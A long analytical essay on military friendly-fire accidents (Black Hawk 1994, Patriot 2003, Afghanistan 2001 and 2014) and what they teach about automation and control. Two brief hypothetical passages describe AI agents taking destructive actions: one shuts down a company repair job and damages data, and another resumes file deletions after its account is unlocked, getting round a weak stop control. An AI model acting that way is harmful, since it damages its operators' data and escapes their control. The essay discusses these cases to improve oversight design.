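The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters discussing them because they had stayed on the radio frequency used on the way to the zone. Leveson and colleagues show that this was less careless than it looks. The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not, so they could not have talked even on the same frequency unless the fighters had turned off the anti-jamming mode. Written orders told F-15 pilots to do this for several types of aircraft but did not list the Black Hawk. Staff had told the task force commander that the helicopters used the other frequency for safety. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter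 pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the jets. The helicopters got new radios after the shootdown.

### Two electronic checks

Mode 1, the simpler of the two IFF checks, used one code inside the zone and another outside it. The Black Hawks were sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told investigators that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.

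GAO found that the Air Force's accident board was mistaken in concluding that the wrong code had prevented a Mode 1 reply. An Air Force task force had worked through the settings the lead pilot described in testimony, and on some of his attempts to identify the helicopters, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode 2 code. Mode 2 was one of the two main checks prescribed for the zone, but the lead pilot had planned to use Modes 1 and 4. Leveson and colleagues misreport GAO's finding as one about Mode 4.

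The failure of Mode 4, the encrypted check, remains unexplained. The printed edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reproduces the board president's opinion, which lists five possible causes. The fighter pilots may have selected the wrong mode, or their equipment may have misread the reply. The helicopters' codes may have been wrong, their two replies may have garbled each other, or the mountains may have blocked the signal. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's evidence pointed to wrongly loaded codes. Tests did little to settle the cause. The wingman's equipment failed to display a Mode 4 test signal, but later laboratory work found no fault that would have mattered. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other's had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working.

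The lead pilot's account of the brief friendly reply also changed. On the day of the shootdown, the pilot reported a positive Mode 4 response. Nine days later, the pilot told the board that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment quirk. Because the absence of a reply proves so little, the one-second reply deserved more weight than the silence that followed, and was at least a reason to slow down.

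### The controllers' silence

The AWACS crew had the information that would have saved the helicopters. A replay of the plane's data tape shows friendly IFF signals from the helicopters starting about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals were intermittent for three minutes and then steady for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. For a while before that, a steady friendly signal came from the place where the fighters had reported an unknown aircraft. The board found no evidence that anyone aboard noticed or acted on it.

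The crew was badly prepared. It was their first day working together, and they had completed only one of two required simulator sessions. That session used old maps and old rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft didn't include Black Hawks. The mission commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced instructors were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was napping. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, quotes the Air Force Secretary writing in 1993 that flying in support of UN peacekeeping needed no special training programmes and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

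Nobody was sure who was responsible for the helicopters. Controllers normally handed an aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone, but they had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border. The first controller therefore kept responsibility for the Black Hawks, but had never looked up the code word the pilots used for their destination, and so thought they were still near the border. When the helicopters' signals faded, a surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to point this out. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.

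The helicopter symbol then disappeared as well. At a later court martial, the senior director explained that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground were watching the same display, he said, and an unconfirmed symbol would have given them a false picture. But removing the symbol made the picture more misleading, because the display then showed empty sky instead of two friendly helicopters whose position was uncertain.

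The airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS, represented the operation's commanders and could order fighters to stop. The accident board cited testimony that this officer had no decision-making authority. GAO found that better-informed witnesses had told the board the opposite, and that an officer in this post had stopped an attack only a week before the shootdown. In that incident, F-15 pilots preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft outside the zone at first ignored the order to break off. The director of air operations afterwards told the F-15 squadron's representative that the airborne officer's word was final.

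The F-15 pilots' orders required them to report unknown aircraft to that officer, but on 14 April they did not. The officer heard them identify the helicopters as Hinds but was considering whether Iraq had set a trap, and did not expect them to fire so soon. GAO thought it hard to say whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

### A look lasting three seconds

The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds, and the wingman for two to three seconds from farther away. At their speed, height and distance, the pilots were unlikely to see the markings. They had little training in recognising Army helicopters, and the photographs they had studied were taken from the ground. None showed a Black Hawk with wing-mounted fuel tanks like those on these two helicopters. The tanks looked like a Hind's weapons.

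The lead pilot's expectations also contributed to the misidentification. The pilot told GAO of seeing no Iraqi flag or hostile behaviour and assuming the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, but conceded that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. The wingman later said that "tally two" meant only that there were two helicopters. The lead pilot took it as agreement that they were Hinds, so the check did not provide the second opinion it was meant to.

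The F-15 pilots had time for another pass. The operation's mission director calculated that they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. The task force commander blamed the haste on rivalry with F-16 pilots. F-16s had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two more F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. This was the commander's opinion about motive, and the commander also flew F-16s. The lead pilot cited other reasons for staying high until the last moment, including the risks of ground fire and of hitting the ground.

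Several of the protections' failures had shared causes. Army helicopters and Air Force jets had separate chains of command that joined only near the top. That separation contributed to the missing flight times, the uncorrected code, the mismatched radios and the confusion among controllers. It also affected the photographs, which the Army had supplied and which showed its own view from the ground. The mountains were another shared cause, since they hid the helicopters from radar, may have blocked their IFF replies and made a careful visual pass harder.

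### Drift and control

Two well-known explanations focus on the organisation rather than the pilots. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and himself a victim of friendly fire, described practical drift, a "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit finds some rules awkward and adopts habits that suit its daily work better. The habits stick because nothing goes wrong as long as the units rarely depend on each other. They become dangerous when the units have to work together and each expects the others to follow the written rules.

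AWACS crews kept helicopters with one controller because transferring them between controllers twice for a short flight across the border was a waste of effort. This worked as long as the helicopters stayed near Zakhu, but it stopped working when a flight went to Irbil.

Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a control problem in which each level of an organisation must enforce limits on the level below, such as the rule that pilots must not fire on friendly aircraft. To do that, each level needs a correct picture of what is happening, the means to intervene and feedback on whether its orders are working. They start with the pilots and move up the hierarchy, examining which of these each level lacked and why the level above allowed it.

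This method finds causes that an examination of only the last eight minutes would miss. The task force commander had some grounds for believing that the fighters and helicopters were properly coordinated. The commander had flown as a passenger on the helicopters and thought the AWACS was following them well. The commander had also seen the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. There was no formal audit to correct that impression. A reorganisation after September 1991 had also abolished, without replacement, the post responsible for coordinating the Army's coordination centre with the air headquarters.

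The two accounts agree on a great deal. Both look beyond the pilots' errors, and Leveson and colleagues accept that local habits had moved away from the rules. But they dispute Snook's claim that the helicopters were not handed over partly because a broken computer terminal had forced two controllers to sit apart. They reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. That is convincing about the formal handover, though they admit that controllers sitting together might have talked more about the traffic.

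If drift were the whole problem, a commander could make the operation safe by getting everyone back to the written rules. On the control account, the operation could still fail because some of the rules were wrong or missing. The evidence on this point favours Leveson and colleagues. F-15 pilots who followed their radio instructions exactly could not have spoken to a Black Hawk, and AWACS crews had no written procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone. Drift does help explain the timing of the accident, and therefore why three years without one were poor evidence of safety.

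Neither account easily explains the pilots' failure to report to the airborne command element. Drift is slow, but a senior officer had restated this rule about a week before. Feedback was working, since commanders had noticed the problem and responded. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation lacked discipline, and victims' relatives complained that the accident board had left the subject out. A systems analysis can make such conduct look like just another product of the system. Leveson and colleagues list it as unsafe behaviour that the rules failed to control, but almost any misconduct fits that description afterwards.

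There were over 130 mistakes, so it also matters which ones made a difference. In *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, Ladkin and Stuphorn applied a stricter method called Why-Because Analysis, which tests whether each event would have happened without another. They started from the accident board's executive summary, so their reasoning is easy to check, but any error in the summary carries over into their result.

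### Punishments and repairs

The military investigated 14 officers. It court-martialled only one, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. Prosecutors charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but dropped the charges after a hearing. The investigating officer at the hearing thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to confirm the target. The lead pilot, who had misidentified the helicopters, testified under immunity and received a letter of reprimand.

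In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force's chief of staff took further disciplinary action. Seven officers received letters recording that they had failed to meet Air Force standards. He also barred both pilots from flying duties, and three controllers from controlling aircraft, for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the disciplinary cases, but it could not rule this out because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who had decided the cases.

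Commanders began making changes within a day. They added helicopter flight times to the daily order, tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters and required a successful Mode 4 check before any aircraft entered the zone. They gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. An F-15 pilot joined the task force staff, filling a post the commander had requested unsuccessfully before the shootdown. The Air Force recertified every AWACS crew by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996.

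An Air Force task force of more than 120 people nevertheless concluded that the shootdown was not a sign of a wider problem in the service. It identified two failures by individual crews: the controllers had not provided an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified the helicopters. The hundreds of corrective actions suggest that the causes went beyond individual crews. In October 1995, 18 months after the shootdown, another team assessed the operation and made 166 more recommendations.

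### Several AI agents and human teams

A group of AI agents and human teams could fail in the same way. Suppose one team at a company runs an agent that shuts down unknown processes on the company's servers. Another team runs an agent for overnight repairs, under an exemption that the first team has never heard of. A monitoring agent has logs that identify the repair job, but it is instructed to raise alarms only about outside attackers. One night the repair job presents an old credential, and the first agent shuts it down halfway through, damaging the company's own data. Every agent has followed its instructions, and testing each one separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

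The 1994 case supports this only in part, since the F-15 pilots broke a rule and made a poor identification. But much of what left them uninformed was normal practice in one unit or another, including the vague flight order, the wrong code and the missing handover. Better pilots might have caught the error, but they would still have been the last remaining safeguard.

Some details of the shootdown apply to AI systems. An agent that loses contact with a friendly system should keep a record of it, marked as uncertain, because deleting the record makes the friendly system look like an intruder when it reappears. Replies should distinguish "nothing known here" from "no friends here", since the fighter pilots had no way to tell these apart. Any agent with information that could stop an attack needs an explicit duty to pass it on, and the agent about to act needs to wait for it. A human supervisor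 who expects to be consulted is no protection if the agent can act without asking. The officer on the AWACS had about eight minutes to intervene after the first radar contact, and software may leave a supervisor only seconds.

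## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Unlike in 1994, when two pilots misidentified friendly helicopters by sight, the first error in the Patriot shootdowns came from the machine, and its operators had a minute or less to notice it.

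The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force reviewed Patriot's performance, reports that the system's job in that campaign was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but Patriot had no orders to defend against aircraft. Each crew died because a battery mistook its aircraft for a missile.

### The Tornado

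At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The board listed eight contributory factors.

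The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They allowed for the many types available worldwide and covered flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A Tornado descending towards the battery met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Perry, Darilek and colleagues (2015) add in *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM*, a RAND history of the war, that no Iraqi aircraft were flying at the time. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, so a real one was unlikely, but the flight profile gave no indication of this.

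The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the battery had been ordered to engage only targets identified as hostile. That order gave little protection, because the identification came from the same computer. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, and therefore counted the rules as a factor in the shootdown.

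Routine checks had not revealed the fault in the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. An AWACS radar aircraft had received correct replies from the lead Tornado, so its crew tracked both Tornados as friendly. They may therefore have missed the wingman's failure to reply.

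Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed this made the accident more likely. But Perry and colleagues write that the Tornado apparently did not reply in any mode while airborne. If its whole IFF set had lost power, the missing codes made no difference.

The battery was also largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The AWACS had marked the Tornado as friendly, but that information did not reach the crew.

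The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but the board's estimate is the best available because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The board also estimated that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

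The two remaining factors concerned the aircraft's route and instructions. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions and fields of fire. There was a separate procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but crews could use it only if they knew of the failure. The board also found that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

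Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister reporting to Parliament, said there was no single cause. His explanation is more useful for prevention because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, and air defences need to handle those failures. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that complex systems can cause accidents through the interaction of parts that have not failed. This case mostly fits that description, since apart from the transponder, the equipment the battery had was working, and the people on both sides were largely following orders.

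### The F-16

On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, damaging the radar but injuring nobody. The crew of another Patriot battery had just killed two men because it feared a missile of this kind.

Early reports largely vindicated the F-16 pilot who had fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's statement that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the battery was preparing to fire, and quoted an expert who thought the pilot "did the right thing". Perry and colleagues, writing after the investigations, say that the pilot wrongly believed the radar was tracking the F-16 to engage it, and did not know there was a Patriot battery in the area.

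The Tornado crews had not known that they were flying over a battery either, and Patriot operators often had little idea which friendly aircraft were nearby. The F-16 incident suggests that automation was only part of the problem in 2003, because in that case a person decided to fire and made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew while lacking much the same information.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

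After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They still needed the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. As Hawley explains, the computer could then select a target and prepare to engage it, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

A serious weakness of this arrangement was that the effect of an order to make a launcher ready depended on a setting in another vehicle. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must still authorise the shot. In automatic mode, if a hostile track is already on the screen, making the launcher ready lets the system fire without further approval.

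Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala reported White's aircraft to its battalion command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre gave it a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the aircraft as a missile, heading for the battery itself, and each report made the others more convincing.

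The operators had reason to expect an attack, because American forces had begun their assault on Baghdad and prewar intelligence briefings had predicted chemical missiles around Karbala. But the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that an Army history listed interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield as a possible factor. If interference was misleading several radars at once, or if the operators were seeing one another's data, the second battery's report was not an independent check.

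The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher engaged. The Post's summary says the centre ordered two missiles launched. The order had that effect, but on Hawley's account the director did not intend it.

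It is still unclear what the radar detected. Hawley believes the track was entirely false, and that the interceptor's own seeker, finding no ballistic missile, picked up the F/A-18 instead. Perry and colleagues suggest that the system merged a false track with the aircraft and kept following the aircraft under a missile symbol. Both accounts are plausible. Riggs (2004) found in *Blue On Blue* that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working, so the best evidence is missing. Riggs, a television reporter, had spent time with the battalion before and during the invasion.

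Riggs's Army sources said that the crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 changed to a missile. The officers there had more time, and they delayed an order to launch while they examined the flight data. That aircraft survived. The next day, the display at the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held back.

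The standby arrangement failed because it relied on leaving one step of an automatic sequence undone, so anyone who completed that step for another reason would set off the rest. A control on an AI agent could have the same fault. Suppose an agent has standing permission to delete old files, and a manager stops it by locking its account. If a technician later unlocks the account to inspect it, the deletions begin. A safer control would require someone to approve the deletion itself.

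### False tracks before the shootdown

Patriot operators knew about false tracks well before White's death. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion wrote daily reports about false missiles, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice.

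Another Patriot unit, in Jordan, had seen similar problems. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from its air defence school, found that batteries in different countries had not shared what they knew about such anomalies, and that crews understood little about the settings loaded into the system or how they affected the air battle. False tracks had appeared in the 1991 war too, according to Perry and colleagues, but the Army did not add them to its training simulations until after the main fighting in 2003.

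Perry and colleagues also record that a Kuwaiti battery fired at a false target on 31 March, two days before the F/A-18 was lost. Early in the war, the missile siren at Camp Doha in Kuwait sounded eight times in 24 hours, and at least two of those alarms were false. Soldiers put on masks and protective clothing each time. The repeated false alarms wore them out and made them less inclined to respond, but the radar crews had orders to treat the same warnings as real.

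### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even a rare error was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for every missile engaged, which the board rounds down to 4,000 to 1.

If a battery wrongly flagged one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about 4.1 false alarms over 41,000 sorties. With the nine real missiles, that would make 13.1 alarms, 31 per cent of them caused by friendly aircraft. A crew that fired at every alarm would therefore be far more likely to kill a friend than the error rate suggests.

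The share depends heavily on the number of real missiles. The table repeats the calculation for three error rates and compares 2003 with a hypothetical campaign in which the enemy fires 900 missiles and friendly aircraft fly just as often.

| Friendly sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Friendly share of alarms, 9 real missiles | Friendly share of alarms, 900 real missiles |
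|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4.4% | 0.05% |

American batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. The two shootdowns amount to roughly one fatal error per 20,000 sorties, although two events are too few for a reliable rate. The calculation also leaves out false tracks, where no aircraft was present, and treats all flights as equally exposed, although a Tornado with a dead transponder descending towards a battery was in far more danger than most.

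Each flight could also pass several radars. The board notes that with about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every unit had detected every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced around 250 false alarms.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal errors this rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no error. Testers would need around 30,000 flights without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

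### Hawley's account

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Patriot's engineers had adapted its firing logic from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft could be at that altitude, and commanders would accept great risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in more crowded and confusing airspace. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, so operators had few ways to influence a decision while the computer was making it.

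The Army at first advised leaving Patriot's automatic mode off. It changed that guidance in 1991, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident in the mode. Hawley wrote the 1992 warning after arguing unsuccessfully with system and training developers. After 1991, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

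Hawley's 2007 study describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. Its causes went beyond the individual operator. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

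Long periods of monitoring made this harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre and requested the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has only been watching must use that minute to work out what is happening before judging whether the machine is right. People who rarely take control also lose practice at it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and concluded that crews with so little preparation should not be in charge of such a lethal weapon.

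Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The crew that fired on the Tornado did send an IFF query, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the computer's classification. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would still have lacked the air picture. In the F/A-18 case, the operators could have seen useful data by pressing a tab. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 had the same type of equipment and took longer to look, which supports Hawley's emphasis on time and scrutiny. However, the evidence for that comparison is thin because it comes from one journalist's unnamed sources.

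Later tests support Hawley more strongly. The Army wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the faults of 2003, but friendly-fire errors and dropped tracks were still frequent in its operational test. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley quotes the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who found after another test that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

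### When automation is needed

Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode because he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators approving each shot would be overwhelmed. Perry and colleagues put the time available to respond in 2003 at 30 to 90 seconds, compared with about four and a half minutes for the longer-range Scuds of 1991. If ten missiles arrive within a minute, a crew dealing with them one at a time has six seconds for each. Crews who trust the system too little in those conditions can also cause deaths on their own side.

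Patriot performed well against the missiles it engaged in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The first interception, on 20 March, stopped a missile that would otherwise have reached an area used by the 101st Airborne Division, where Riggs reports there were about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Patriot may therefore have saved many more friendly lives than it took. But according to the Arms Control Association, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot stopped none of the cruise missiles.

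On 23 June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar without American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the 44 American soldiers involved. He asked listeners to imagine a lieutenant of 25 or 26 directing the engagement after years of deployments spent waiting for such a day. Long waits evidently do not always end in failure, but a successful defence against missiles does not test how safely a battery treats friendly aircraft.

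The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but concluded that this design was poorly suited to the conditions of 2003. The table shows why both can be true. Changing modes to suit the threat is therefore sensible, but it will not always be enough. The board expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which would create strong pressure to automate while friendly aircraft were still at risk.

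### The remedies and their cost

The most drastic remedy came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. In 2017 the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

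American batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion. Iraq continued to fire, although Hawley says that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Perry and colleagues record three rockets on 3 April, which fell outside Patriot coverage and did no damage. On 7 April an Iraqi missile hit an American brigade's headquarters near Baghdad, killing two journalists and disabling the headquarters for about an hour. Its type is uncertain, and it is not known whether a Patriot with freedom to fire could have stopped it, so it is also unknown whether the restriction led to any deaths. The absence of further shootdowns does not show that the batteries had become better at identification, because they were no longer firing.

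The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly approve each engagement. Hawley thinks it has the intended benefit of standby launchers without the drawback. It lets the crew properly check a target before firing, but only if they have time and something other than the computer's label to judge by.

Other changes addressed the lack of information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios linking battalion command centres to higher headquarters, and software to classify objects and match tracks more accurately. The Army also tested a larger battalion command post, modelled on those of Navy ships, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for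 aircraft and a proper repair of Mode 4. It could not understand why this IFF system's poor performance in exercises had never led to a repair.

Training proved harder to change. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and routine transfers kept moving people out of their posts before they became expert. Hawley's team got good results from a trial in which experienced operators coached crews through repeated practice on difficult cases. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army largely failed to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

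Britain also changed its aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to exchange a test query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and for the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. With either measure, the crew on 22 March could have learned that their transponder was not replying while they still had time to use the procedure for returning without it.

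## Two air strikes on American troops in Afghanistan, 2001 and 2014

In two air strikes on American troops in Afghanistan, people chose the target and the equipment worked as built, but its users misunderstood it. In 2001 an airman did not realise which position a GPS receiver was displaying, and in 2014 a bomber crew did not know what its camera could detect. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, trusted a computer that had misidentified an aircraft.

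### The bomb at Showali Kowt

In early December 2001 a US Army Special Forces team was escorting Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, towards Kandahar. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* describes two days of fighting for the village of Showali Kowt, 10 miles from the city. On the morning of 5 December some Taliban were still on ridges across the river, and a commander from a newly arrived second team called for air strikes.

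The fullest account of what went wrong is Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report that relies on one unnamed senior defence official:

1. An Air Force controller on the ground used a GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position for a Navy F/A-18, in minutes and seconds.
2. Minutes later a B-52 was approaching. Its crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again and recorded it.
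3. The receiver's battery died, and the controller replaced it.
4. The receiver came back on showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to. The controller took this for the target and radioed it to the bomber.

The B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the hill where the Americans and Karzai's fighters had gathered. The bomb went where the controller sent it, though early that day Jelinek (2001), in *3 Americans killed, 19 wounded by 'friendly fire'*, reported that it had missed its target.

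The Los Angeles Times gives much the same explanation, also from anonymous officials, so the two reports may not be independent. Central Command had not published an explanation by late March 2002. The battery explanation is therefore probable, but less well established than the findings of a published inquiry.

The bomb killed three Green Berets. The Daily Collegian's *Three killed in operations in Afghanistan* (2001) names them as Jefferson Davis, Daniel Petithory and Brian Cody Prosser, and reports 20 Americans injured, one more than the Pentagon's first count. The number of Afghan dead is disputed. *Defense Department Report, December 5* gives five, while Karzai's brother and a wounded bodyguard both told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died. A Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge them and that "we do not have good numbers." The higher figure is more credible,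 because the official one dates from the first hours after the bombing and nobody kept a tally of the Afghans. Karzai was in a building nearby and was cut by flying glass.

### Checks and changes after 2001

Reading the coordinates back over the radio would not have exposed the error, since the controller would have compared them with the same wrong display. Two other checks could have done so:

- **Distance to the target.** The distance from the controller's own position to the coordinates on the screen was zero, while the Taliban were across a river.
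- **The earlier coordinates.** The controller had sent the F/A-18 a position for the same Taliban outpost minutes before. The change of format made this comparison difficult. In a made-up example, 31° 45′ 36″ and 31.7600° are the same latitude, but few people would see that at a glance with a bomber overhead.

The official in Loeb's report called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and said that the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem. Neither newspaper reports any change to the receiver. Training alone is a weak remedy because it relies on every controller remembering an odd feature of the device in combat. The feature is reasonable in a navigation aid, which is mainly used to show users where they are, but it became dangerous when controllers also took target coordinates from the same screen.

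### The ridge in the Gaza Valley

On 9 June 2014, a task force of US and Afghan soldiers spent the day clearing the Gaza Valley in Zabul province before an election. The task force had 95 soldiers, according to CBS News' *Why were five U.S. soldiers killed by an American bomber in Afghanistan?* That evening they waited for helicopters while a B-1B bomber circled overhead. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) uses video, radio traffic and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

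At 19:49 one group reported that it was under fire. Its leader, Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, sent some of the soldiers up a nearby ridge to get out of the low ground. Two of them had radios that did not work, so McDonald called one back and sent up another soldier as a communications link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* says that the soldiers moved without informing their commander. But Central Command's report says that someone, whose name is redacted, heard about the move over the team's radio, and that the news did not spread properly among the people directing the strike.

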